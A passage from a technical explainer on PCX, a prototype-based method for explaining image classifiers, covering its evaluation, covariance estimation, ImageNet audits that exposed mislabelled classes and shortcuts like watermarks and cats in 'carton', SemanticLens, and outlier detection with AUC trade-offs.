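| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
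| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 35.5 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |

Coverage, the measure closest to the purpose of PCX, is the share of new predictions that the method assigns to the correct sub-strategy. Nobody knows the true sub-strategies of a network, so Dreyer and colleagues treated classes as "known sub-strategies" instead. They took eight classes from one family of animals, such as terriers, primates or snakes, and computed eight prototypes from their relevance vectors. They repeated this seven times for each of seven families, choosing the classes at random. They built the prototypes from half of the training images and tested them on the other half.

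Guessing among eight classes would give a coverage of 12.5 per cent, so LRP did far better than chance. It also did far better than activation. The outlier test used the same groups and measured how well the likelihood separated images of the eight classes from images of five other classes in the same family. In this test, maximum activation was only slightly better than guessing.

These results show that LRP relevances separate related species. They are weaker evidence that PCX finds real strategies within one class, because training corrects a network whenever it confuses a leopard with a jaguar but doesn't require it to distinguish flamingos in water from flamingo heads.

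Relevance may also have an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have within a class. In the remote control and laptop example, the same activations of 4 and 5 gave relevances of 12 and −5 for one class and −8 and 10 for the other. After normalisation, these become (0.71, −0.29) and (−0.44, 0.56). The two vectors are far apart only because they explain different class scores. If each animal's vector explained the score of its own class, part of the separation came from the choice of score. All the sub-strategies of one class share a score, so the choice of score can't help to tell them apart.

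The ways of calculating the vectors differed much less in faithfulness. The researchers measured this by switching off concepts in order of their rank in the nearest prototype. For VGG, LRP scored 12.2 and maximum activation 11.9. One reason for the small gap may be that the test continued until every concept was off. All rankings therefore end with the same model output, and only the outputs before that point can differ.

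Stability measures whether prototypes fitted to different parts of the data resemble one another, and sparseness measures how far a prototype is from giving every concept equal weight. Maximum activation produced the most stable and least sparse prototypes. These results are probably connected, because vectors that spread their weight over hundreds of channels resemble one another even if they come from different images. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that they describe a class well.

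Coverage also depends on the relevance method. Activation times gradient did as well as LRP on VGG and ResNet, where the two methods are nearly equivalent. EfficientNet uses a different non-linear function, and its coverage was 50.8 per cent with activation times gradient but 71.3 per cent with LRP. A combination of LRP rules that many researchers prefer for heatmaps gave lower coverage on all three networks. This combination passes relevance only along positive contributions in the convolutional layers, so it may discard evidence against a class that helps distinguish related classes.

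### Choosing how many prototypes to use

With a single prototype, the ImageNet class "fireboat" appears as boats spraying a little water. Two prototypes separate fireboats that spray water from those that don't, and four also distinguish them by how strong their fountains are. The right number depends on the purpose. Two might be enough for a quick summary, but someone looking for a rare shortcut may need more.

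Too few prototypes can make an unusual prediction seem ordinary. If one Gaussian covered both groups of flamingos in the example above, its mean would lie halfway between A and B, at 0.225 for water and 0.325 each for feathers and red. A prediction with these relevances would count as perfectly typical, although few flamingos in either group have similar ones. With two prototypes, the same prediction has a squared distance of about 7.4 from A and 21 from B. Only about 6 per cent of the predictions that belong to A would lie at least that far from A.

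Dreyer and colleagues found that adding prototypes improved coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but made the prototypes less stable. Adding prototypes hardly changed faithfulness when they tested it by switching off all concepts in turn, but improved it when they switched off only the most relevant 10 per cent, presumably because the nearest prototype was more similar to the image when there were more to choose from. They left choosing the number of prototypes automatically to future work.

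One practical approach is to increase the number of prototypes gradually and watch which images move between groups. In slides on PCX, Lapuschkin (2024) suggests following each image from one grouping to the next to reveal a hierarchy of subclasses. For the fireboats, this would show whether the boats with strong fountains came from the earlier group of spraying boats or from several groups. A prototype that keeps the same images as the number rises is more likely to reflect a lasting difference in the network's reasons than one that appears at only one number.

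### Estimating how concepts vary together

A simpler version of PCX could use k-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest mean and ignores covariance. Dreyer and colleagues compared k-means with mixtures in two steps. They first replaced the k-means centres with the fitted mixture's means, keeping straight-line distance, and then replaced that distance with the mixture's likelihood. The figures are again for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

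| Means | Measure of fit | Coverage | Outlier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Straight-line distance | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
| Mixture | Straight-line distance | 56.1 / 63.9 / 68.6 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 77.7 |
| Mixture | Likelihood | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the likelihood, which uses the covariance. It helped most with outliers when there were few prototypes. But the clustering algorithm mattered much less than what was measured. Replacing k-means with the full mixture raised coverage by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, while replacing maximum activation with LRP raised it by 27 to 35 points.

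The covariance is also hard to estimate. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct variances and covariances. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. If eight prototypes divide them evenly, each has about 160. The differences of 160 points from their mean can span at most 159 directions, which leaves at least 353 directions with no measured variation. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it is undefined without some correction. The problem is worse for CUB-200, where a class has only about 30 training images.

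One of the two main ways that software for fitting mixtures deals with this is to use a simpler matrix. scikit-learn, the library that Dreyer and colleagues cite, offers four types. A full matrix for each prototype has 131,328 entries. A tied matrix has the same number, but all the prototypes of a class share it. A diagonal matrix keeps only the 512 variances, and a spherical one uses the same variance for every channel. The last two are much easier to estimate, but they can't detect unusual combinations such as water and red.

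The other way is to add a small constant to each variance, and its size can decide whether a prediction counts as an outlier. A deviation of 0.003 in a direction with no measured variation adds 9 to the squared distance if the constant is 0.000001, but only 0.9 if it is 0.00001. With hundreds of such directions, the constant can matter more than the measured variation. A deviation of 0.003 is larger than the average absolute share of a channel, which is about 0.002 when there are 512 channels.

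Dreyer and colleagues' formula gives each prototype its own covariance matrix, and their analysis of concept pairs requires the off-diagonal entries. They acknowledge that the covariance estimate becomes unstable with few data points but do not say how they stabilised it. Anyone using their likelihoods as a warning signal would need to repeat the analysis with different stabilising constants and check whether the same predictions stand out.

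### Channels that respond to unrelated things

PCX assumes that each channel represents one concept, which is sometimes false. In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues examined the 2,048 channels just before the output of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. One channel responded to both lipstick and wild boar, and another to both printed letters and orcas. If the second channel has a share of 0.10 in two predictions, PCX treats them as alike on that channel, even if it responded to letters in one image and an orca in the other.

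To estimate how common such channels are, they collected the 100 images that activated each channel most and cropped them to the relevant part. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were and divided each channel's crops into two groups. For a few hundred channels, the two groups were clearly different. Most other channels appeared to respond to one kind of thing.

PURE is a method for splitting mixed channels. A channel that responds to both letters and orcas probably gets its input from different lower channels in each case. For each of the 100 images, PURE calculates how much every channel in the layer below contributed, then groups the images by these contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual" channel, and PURE assigns a new image to the group with the most similar contributions. The resulting groups were more visually uniform, as measured by CLIP, than groups based on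 activations.

CLIP doesn't always separate concepts correctly. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the network apparently used the same feature for both. A channel that looks like a mixture to a person may encode a single feature, and splitting it would then make the explanation less faithful. Using virtual channels in PCX would also lengthen the concept vector and make its covariance even harder to estimate.

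The opposite problem arises when several channels respond to the same thing. If two channels both detect red, relevance can move from one to the other without any change a person would recognise. The difference vector would then show one concept as overused and the other as underused. A well-estimated covariance could correct for this by capturing that one channel's relevance usually falls when the other's rises, but estimating it well requires enough training images.

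In PCX, a concept can be a single channel or a direction in latent space, meaning a weighted combination of channels. Dreyer and colleagues chose single channels because they are simpler and reproduce the activations exactly, whereas some methods for finding directions only approximate them. They consider it an open question which concepts are easiest to understand.

A more radical solution is to define the concepts outside the network. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) object that channels often mix meanings and that the internal features of two networks are usually not comparable. Because of the second problem, someone who replaces a VGG network with a ResNet can't subtract one network's prototypes from the other's. Their method, DictXAI, expresses each image as a sum of elements from a fixed dictionary,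 such as edges of known size and angle, plus a remainder. It then divides the class score among these elements. Relevances for two networks would refer to the same elements, so they could be compared directly. However, a dictionary of edges has no entry for "feathers" or "water", so the flamingo's explanation would lose the terms that make it easy to read.

### Medical data and vision transformers

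Later work with PCX shows why the prototypes need as much attention as the outliers. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added artificial shortcuts to one class in each of several medical datasets. For example, they brightened chest X-rays of enlarged hearts and added static noise to one channel of electrocardiograms from patients with a thickened heart muscle. When they looked for network channels that behaved differently from the rest, a ruler in photographs of skin cancer stood out, but the brightness and the noise were harder to find. PCX revealed both. A shortcut shared by many images of a class becomes one of the usual strategies rather than an outlier. They also point out that unusual reasoning can be medically valid, for instance when the network uses a legitimate but rare sign.

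Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX only on convolutional networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes information between patches through an operation called attention. Pahde and colleagues searched for and corrected shortcuts in models that included a vision transformer, but their PCX results for brightness and static noise came from convolutional networks.

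Extending PCX to transformers seems feasible, because versions of LRP for attention already exist. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) tested one of them, AttnLRP, on vision transformers of three sizes, along with a new variant that also assigns relevance to the information about each patch's position. One test removed the parts of an image that the explanation rated least relevant first, so the prediction should hold for longer if the explanation is good. The new variant scored 3.97 points higher than AttnLRP on average. This supports the variant's heatmaps, but PCX would also need hidden features that each stand for one recognisable concept.

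*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) describes a method for vision transformers that, like PCX, uses Gaussian means and covariances. Each of its Gaussians represents a single concept found in image patches, whereas a Gaussian in PCX represents a whole pattern of concept relevances, such as high relevance for water, some for feathers and a little for red.

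## What prototypes revealed about ImageNet classifiers

Fitting prototypes to a class also groups its training images by how a network recognised them, so PCX can be used to audit both the network and the data. Dreyer and colleagues audited networks trained on ImageNet this way. They usually fitted eight prototypes per class and showed the six training images closest to each one, along with the number of images it covered. With eight prototypes, a reviewer looks at 48 photographs per class instead of as many as 1,300. For some classes, they also listed the most relevant concepts.

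Some groups reflected ordinary variety within a class, while others came from wrong labels, shortcuts or damaged images. PCX doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a person has to work out what each group means.

### Ordinary variety

EfficientNet's prototypes for "hen" separated brown, white and black hens. VGG-16's prototypes for "ice bear" (ImageNet's name for the polar bear) separated bears on ice, bears in water and bears against a grey background. ResNet-18 had separate prototypes for bald eagles flying over water and bald eagles sitting on branches.

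A network can reasonably recognise white hens and black hens by different concepts. The surroundings of the bears and eagles are harder to judge, because the prototypes don't show whether ice alone would raise the score for "ice bear". For the fireboats in the previous section, the water jet was a shortcut, even though it is a natural thing to see on a fireboat. PCX's separation of boats that spray water from boats that don't looks harmless, but *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that large numbers of photographs of fountains with a water jet were misclassified as "fireboat".

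One prototype for "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, showed whole trees with no visible nuts. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether such photographs belong in the training data. They suggest that PCX could instead attach a warning to later predictions that fall near this prototype.

### Wrong labels

Some prototypes showed the wrong object. The class "lacewing", a family of insects with transparent wings, included a group of Leopard Lacewing butterflies. "Passenger car" means a railway carriage in ImageNet, but the class also contained buses and ordinary cars. "Lynx" included Blue Lynx Ragdolls, which are domestic cats, and "tiger cat" included tigers. Dreyer and colleagues attributed these errors to ambiguous names, since ImageNet's creators collected the images by searching for the class labels.

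*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains why the later checks didn't remove such images. Paid online workers saw each image with its proposed label and a definition, and only had to confirm that the object was present. They couldn't suggest a different label. The definition of "tiger cat" was "a cat having a striped coat", which a tiger arguably satisfies.

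To estimate the size of the problem, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images of three classes. Each column of the table shows the percentage of one class's images that OpenCLIP gave each label.

| OpenCLIP's label | "Tabby" class | "Tiger cat" class | "Tiger" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4 | 57.2 | 0.1 |
| Tiger cat | 8.5 | 6.9 | 0 |
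| Tiger | 0 | 23.8 | 99.2 |
| Other | 15.1 | 12.1 | 0.7 |

OpenCLIP recognised nearly all the images in the "tiger" class and didn't mistake any tabbies for tigers, so it is credible that about 24 per cent of the "tiger cat" images (roughly 300 of 1,300) show tigers. The low figure for "tiger cat" itself is less informative, because the definitions of "tabby" and "tiger cat" overlap. Tigers also make up a significant part of this class in the validation set, which researchers normally use to measure accuracy. A network that labels one of those tigers a "tiger cat" is therefore marked correct.

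The tigers also affected PCX's assessment of a real tiger cat. ResNet-18 correctly labelled a photograph of an orange cat asleep on a jaguar-print blanket, but the prediction was an outlier. The nearest of six prototypes was a tiger, which had stripes like the cat's. The prediction was unusual partly because cat-like and jaguar-like concepts were more relevant than usual, and partly because the cat's eyes were closed.

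Prototypes could show the wrong animal in many of ImageNet's animal classes. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3 per cent of the ImageNet wildlife images it examined had the wrong label. Only two of 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species. If the training images for that class are mislabelled as often, its prototypes probably show other animals, and a real black-footed ferret would be an outlier.

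### Shortcuts and damaged images

Other prototypes showed the right object together with something that often accompanies it. Dog concepts were relevant in two of VGG-16's eight prototypes for "tennis ball", and concepts related to people were relevant in a third. Fences were highly relevant in one prototype for "white wolf". "Bucket" and "carton" each had a prototype for cats. These labels are correct, but a network that uses dogs as evidence for "tennis ball" may predict that label for images that contain a dog and no ball.

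The ostrich in the previous section was also behind a fence, and PCX flagged it because fences were unusual in that class. But enough white wolves were photographed behind fences to form a prototype, so PCX would treat another such photograph as normal.

When VGG-16 recognised an ambulance in a very low-resolution photograph, PCX flagged the prediction because a blur concept was unusually relevant. For "milk can", however, two of ResNet-18's eight prototypes had high relevance on blur, as did one of VGG-16's prototypes for the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck. These classes and "Windsor tie" contained many low-resolution training images, and the networks had learned to use the poor quality as evidence for the class.

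One of ResNet-18's prototypes for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, showed men in uniform whose heads were outside the picture. The uniforms were highly relevant, while a concept for dome-like shapes had almost no relevance. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, a common training technique that varies the images, for example by cropping them at random. If a crop removes the helmet but keeps the label, the network has to learn the label from whatever is left. The original photographs are labeled correctly, so the crops need checking rather than the labels.

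### The watermark and the cats in "carton"

The "carton" class has two shortcuts, and PCX gives different results for them. The first is the Chinese watermark from the opening section. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted a single prototype to VGG-16's predictions, the watermark dominated it. The watermark is grey, covers the entire image and is easy to miss in print.

A reviewer has to interpret the prototype somewhat to recognise the watermark in it. The reference images for one of the relevant channels show spiderwebs. Dreyer and colleagues think this channel responds to thin lines, which occur in the watermark and in the printing on boxes. A reviewer who saw only the spiderwebs might not connect them with a watermark.

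Anders and colleagues had already used SpRAy to find the watermark in the same pretrained VGG-16, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes. Finding it again is a useful check on PCX, but it is weaker evidence that PCX would find a shortcut nobody knew about.

The second shortcut was to associate cats with cartons. When Dreyer and colleagues used a single prototype, photographs of cats sitting in cartons formed a group of outliers with low likelihoods. The network still gave "carton" a high probability for these images, so its confidence would not have revealed the problem. With eight prototypes, one represented the cats.

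An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the outlier check. Suppose 5 per cent of the carton photographs contain a cat, and a cat concept accounts for 0.30 ± 0.05 of the total relevance in these photographs and 0.02 ± 0.02 in the others. A single Gaussian fitted to all the photographs has a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.065, so a typical photograph with a cat is a clear outlier, about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean. With two prototypes, one for each group, the same photograph lies exactly at the mean of its nearest prototype, and comparing the two no longer shows any deviation. Its likelihood is still lower than that of a plain carton, because the cat prototype is broader and has only 5 per cent of the weight.

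The network is the same regardless of the number of prototypes. Using too few can hide an unusual mixture of concepts, as in the flamingo example, but adding more can make a strategy that was flagged as unusual look normal.

### Why typical predictions still need review

A check that approves every prediction close to a prototype would approve images of cartons that the network classified using the watermark. With eight prototypes, it would also approve those classified using a cat in the image.

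The same check can raise doubts about good predictions. The sleeping tiger cat was an outlier in a class full of tigers, and a carton without a watermark would be less typical in a class where most images had one. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it rejects rare but sound predictions while still accepting those closest to a bad prototype.

A better algorithm for fitting prototypes would not remove this problem either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why by citing a theoretical result that two different causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. If a manufacturer printed those Chinese characters on all its cartons, the training photographs might look much the same, and the characters would be real evidence of a carton. Ruling this out requires knowing where the characters came from.

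A person therefore needs to review each prototype and record a verdict before closeness to it counts as a reason to trust a prediction. Predictions near the brown hens could be accepted, while those near the watermark, the cats or the headless soldiers would carry a warning, however typical they were. This extends the suggestion that Dreyer and colleagues made for the buckeye trees. With eight prototypes for each of 1,000 classes, a reviewer would have to examine 8,000 prototypes per network and start again after retraining.

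### What the audit did not test

Dreyer and colleagues present their findings as examples. They don't report how many classes they inspected or what share of the prototypes had a problem, so we can't tell from the audit how common shortcuts are. We also don't know how many shortcuts PCX missed, or how often a harmless group would have looked suspicious to a reviewer, because there was no list of known problems to compare the results with.

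The examples also come from different networks and layers. The hens come from EfficientNet, the white wolves from VGG-16 and the milk cans from ResNet-18. The tennis balls come from VGG-16 too, but from one convolutional layer earlier than most of its other examples. Each finding shows that at least one network had a certain group of predictions at one layer, but other networks may not have the same group.

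The audit's most important omission was interventions. LRP assigned relevance to the cats, but every photograph in that group also contained a carton, so the high probability for "carton" doesn't prove that the cat contributed. This could have been tested by editing the cat out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on the horse photograph, or by using photographs of cats without cartons. *Spurious Features Everywhere* took the second approach for 100 ImageNet classes, using real images that showed only the suspected shortcut, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. This avoids the artefacts that editing can introduce.

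In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) also tested the watermark, adding seven random characters at a random position in each of 998 ImageNet photographs. They made one version with Chinese characters and others with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. For each of 20 networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they measured how well every class score separated the altered photographs from the originals.

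Chinese characters had by far the largest effect, and they raised the scores of classes that have nothing to do with text. Besides "carton", these included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The other scripts mainly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is legitimate evidence. Any added text covers part of the image, but this probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since it should have changed the scores similarly for all four scripts.

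In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Some class scores in the 20 networks fell when the characters appeared. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that adding watermarks to the ImageNet test images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent.

These experiments confirm that the watermark influences many networks, but they don't test the effect of cats, fences or dogs. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut tends to increase its reliance on others. A network that could no longer use the watermark might therefore rely more on cats, or on the website names and timestamps that, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, appear in the corner of many carton images. *Peel, Don't Whack* adds that any set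 of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, so repeating the audit after each correction would be sensible.

### Searching a network with words

Reviewing thousands of prototypes by eye is slow, and a reviewer may misread what a channel responds to. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work. The study was due to appear in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025).

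SemanticLens describes each channel by the images that activate it most, usually 30. It uses CRP to crop these images to the relevant part, passes the crops through CLIP or a similar model, and averages the resulting vectors. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, a person can search the network's channels with words. A search for "watermark" in a version of ResNet-50 found channels that responded to watermarks and other text laid over an image. CRP can then show which classes use those channels.

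To audit a class, the reviewer writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. SemanticLens compares every channel with both lists. If *ϑ<sub>k</sub>* is the vector for channel *k*, *v* is the vector for a concept on the list, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the vector for an empty text and *s* is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the channel's score for that list is

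$$a_k=\max_{v}\left[s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(v_0,\vartheta_k)\right]$$

Suppose a channel's closest match on the list of spurious concepts is "palm tree", at a similarity of 0.27, and its closest match on the list of valid concepts is "curved horns", at 0.17. Its similarity to the empty text is 0.20. Subtracting this from each gives a spurious score of 0.07 and a valid score of −0.03. If the channel is also highly relevant for "ox", the network is probably using palm trees to recognise oxen.

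Dreyer and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 used channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people to recognise "ox", alongside channels for horns and fur. They then tested the network on artificially generated images without an ox. When an image contained only one of the three spurious concepts, its "ox" score was still easy to tell from those of real ox photographs, with an AUC above 98 per cent. The three concepts together misled the network much more. When an Indian person pulled a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 91 per cent, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of the images. Unlike the PCX audit, this one tested whether the suspected features changed the output, although generated images may differ from photographs in other ways.

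In all 26 other ImageNet classes examined, some of the relevant channels did not match a valid concept. For example, the network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

This result depends heavily on the lists of valid and spurious concepts. The valid concepts for "red fox" included "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a channel for snow could count as valid for a fox but not for a shovel. A person still has to decide which surroundings are acceptable and inspect the channels that match neither list. Dreyer and colleagues found the channels for palm trees and Indian people through this inspection, then added them to the spurious concepts for "ox".

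The labels can be wrong too, especially when a channel responds to several unrelated things, as many did in VGG-16. SemanticLens also examines channels one at a time, so it doesn't show which combinations of concepts are usual for a class or how typical a new prediction is. It could help a reviewer name the concepts in a PCX prototype, but it doesn't replace the prototype.

### Correcting a skin cancer classifier

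The medical example in the SemanticLens study shows how difficult it can be to remove a shortcut after finding it. The classifier was a VGG-16 that distinguished melanoma from other skin conditions in magnified photographs. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions to compare the classifier's channels with the signs that dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry, ragged borders and unusual colours.

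Some channels matched these signs, but others responded to red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales, none of which should influence a diagnosis. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while the scales were slightly more relevant for "melanoma".

The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, they switched off 40 of the 512 channels in a late layer. In the second, they removed training images that contained the artefacts, pasted artefacts at random onto the remaining images and retrained the network. Both corrections improved accuracy on test images without artefacts. The gain was largest for melanomas, where accuracy rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent.

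The two methods differed far more than this small improvement suggests. When the researchers added a red tint to the test images, the accuracy of the network with 40 channels switched off still fell by more than 20 per cent on images without melanoma. Switching off channels also did little to reduce the network's sensitivity to added rulers and plasters. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of the artefacts.

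The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret, however, because red skin had counted as evidence for "other", so a red tint should have made the network more likely to classify these images correctly. The tint may have lowered accuracy by changing the lesion as well as the skin around it. Each new pixel was 70 per cent of the original colour and 30 per cent of a fixed pink, which reduced every colour difference in the image by 30 per cent. The test may therefore have measured sensitivity to altered colours and contrast as well as reliance on red skin.

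Bykov and colleagues had more success removing features. They ranked the features of DenseNet-161, another ImageNet network, by how strongly each responded to Chinese watermarks. They then left out the most sensitive 0.5 per cent and trained a new final layer for a different set of photographs. This greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10 per cent of the features did not significantly affect its accuracy. This may have worked better than the skin cancer experiment because they chose features by their measured response to the watermark instead of by their labels, and because the new final layer could learn to classify without the removed features.

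## Using distance from prototypes to flag unusual images

Reviewing prototypes in advance helps only with images that resemble one of them. A deployed classifier will also receive images unlike anything in its training data, and it will still assign each one to a class. PCX can flag such images by comparing each prediction's log-likelihood under the predicted class with a threshold. Predictions below the threshold go to a person for review.

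To set the threshold, a developer can compute the likelihoods of many ordinary images that were not used to fit the mixture, and pick the value that 95 per cent of them exceed. The mixture gives higher likelihoods to the images it was fitted to, so a threshold based on those would flag too many new images. It is difficult to set a threshold for small classes. CUB-200 has only about 29 test images per species, so one or two photographs would decide where the lowest 5 per cent begins.

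### What AUC leaves out

Researchers usually report such a detector's AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unusual image as less typical than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUC covers all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common unusual images are. But a user has to work with one threshold, and if unusual images are rare, most warnings may be false even if the AUC is high.

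Suppose a bird classifier receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show no bird, and its detector has an AUC of 98 per cent. Suppose also that the log-likelihoods of both kinds of photograph follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows what the user would see at three thresholds.

| Bird photographs accepted | False alarms | Photographs without a bird caught | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
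| 95% | 495 | 90 of 100 | 15% |
| 99% | 99 | 72 of 100 | 42% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 43 of 100 | 81% |

At the first threshold, a person would look at 585 photographs to find 90 without a bird, and might soon stop taking the warnings seriously. At the last threshold, most warnings would be right, but the detector would miss more than half of the photographs without a bird. If 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs had no bird, 67 per cent of the warnings at the first threshold would be right, with the same detector and the same AUC.

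Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can also have quite different error rates at the threshold that matters. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, tested whether several networks trained on photographs of scenes could recognise flowers as foreign. One of their own networks had an AUC of 85.5 per cent, slightly better than the 84.7 per cent they obtained from ProtoPNet's class probabilities. But when they set the threshold to identify 95 per cent of one kind of image correctly, their network got 65.7 per cent of the other kind wrong, compared with 47.8 per cent for ProtoPNet.

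### Testing PCX on images from other datasets

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source or domain than the training data. They trained three networks on the CUB-200 bird dataset, then showed them scenes from LSUN and Places365, images from a texture dataset, and ImageNet images from non-bird classes. They scored each image by its likelihood under the predicted class or, in a simpler version of PCX, by its straight-line distance from the prototype.

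PCX was compared with three established detectors. Softmax confidence is the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. It depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 7 for "remote control" and 2 for "laptop" give the same confidence as scores of 1 and −4, about 99 per cent. The Energy method also depends on how high the scores are, so it would rate an image with the second pair of scores as much less familiar. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of a class.

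The table gives AUCs in per cent. The first three columns average the results of Dreyer and colleagues over the four sources of foreign images. The other columns give Dreyer and colleagues' own overall averages for networks trained on each dataset.

| Detector | VGG, birds | ResNet, birds | EfficientNet, birds | All CUB-200 | All CIFAR-10 | All ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, mixture | 98.3 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
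| PCX, straight-line distance | 96.9 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 91.2 | 93.8 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 95.4 | 96.0 | 70.8 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.7 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX did best on the bird networks, but its lead of more than ten points over Energy comes mostly from EfficientNet. On that network, Energy had an AUC of 47.7 per cent for LSUN, slightly worse than guessing. On the other two networks, Energy averaged 95.7 per cent and PCX 98.5. The Mahalanobis method had an even lower AUC for LSUN on VGG, 16.9 per cent, which means it usually rated the scenes as more typical than the birds.

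Straight-line distance did almost as well as the mixture on birds, so the relevances probably account for most of PCX's success there. The covariance helped more on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, where it raised the average from 80.9 to 87.2 per cent. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CUB-200 has about 30, so the covariance is much easier to estimate on CIFAR-10.

Energy was slightly better than PCX on average for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. This may be partly because PCX compares only the proportions of the relevances, which can look normal even when there is very little evidence for any class. Energy would detect this lack of evidence, so using both detectors might catch more foreign images than either alone.

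These results don't show whether dividing a class into sub-strategies helps, because Dreyer and colleagues used a single Gaussian for each class.

The foreign images were also quite easy to recognise, because a bedroom has little in common with a bird. Even softmax confidence had an AUC of about 99 per cent on LSUN. A bird classifier in use may well receive more photographs of unfamiliar bird species than of bedrooms. In the earlier test with related animals, PCX had an AUC of only 70.9 to 82.8 per cent. With the bell curves assumed above, a detector with an AUC in that range that accepts 95 per cent of ordinary images would catch only about 19 to 38 per cent of the unusual ones.

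### The blurred photograph that passed as a Windsor tie

In one failure in this test, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet labelled a blurred LSUN photograph "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the prediction as normal. It did so because blur, the most relevant concept in the photograph, was also highly relevant in the prototype. The class had many low-resolution training images, and blur was highly relevant in two of its eight prototypes.

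The likelihood worked as intended, since blur is one of the features the network usually uses to predict "Windsor tie". But blur made the same network's ambulance prediction an outlier. Whether PCX flags a blurred photograph therefore depends on which class the network predicts.

Dreyer and colleagues point out that explaining such a failure can reveal a flaw in the network, whereas a detector that gives only a number can't. However, they knew the photograph came from LSUN, so they had a reason to examine it. In ordinary use, nobody would look at the explanation of a prediction that passed the check. A reviewer would have to find the blur prototype beforehand and attach a warning to it, as with the other typical but unsound reasons.

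The averages in the table may also understate this kind of failure. Dreyer and colleagues ran the ImageNet test on only the first 50 of the 1,000 classes. These are all animals, so "Windsor tie" is not among them.

### Good explanations and good detection in one network

Chong and colleagues tried to build explanation and outlier detection into the classifier itself. They used an ordinary trained network's class probabilities to train a second network, which compares each input with whole training images called prototypes. During training, the method repeatedly replaces the prototypes that contribute least to the predictions. The outlier score is 1 minus the input's average similarity to its closest prototypes. For example, if the three closest have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.2. Similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8.

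They tried six ways of calculating the similarity. The table shows three of them for networks trained on LSUN, whose scenes were the ordinary images this time. The foreign images were photographs of flowers, scenes with random strokes drawn on them and scenes with altered colours. The last three columns are AUCs based on the 20 closest prototypes.

| How the network compares images | Accuracy | Flowers | Strokes | Altered colours |
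|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages each channel over the image first | 82.9% | 99.3% | 69.2% | 85.2% |
| Matches each position to the most similar one in the prototype | 82.5% | 98.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Also gives more weight to the positions that match well | 83.5% | 90.6% | 70.2% | 70.7% |

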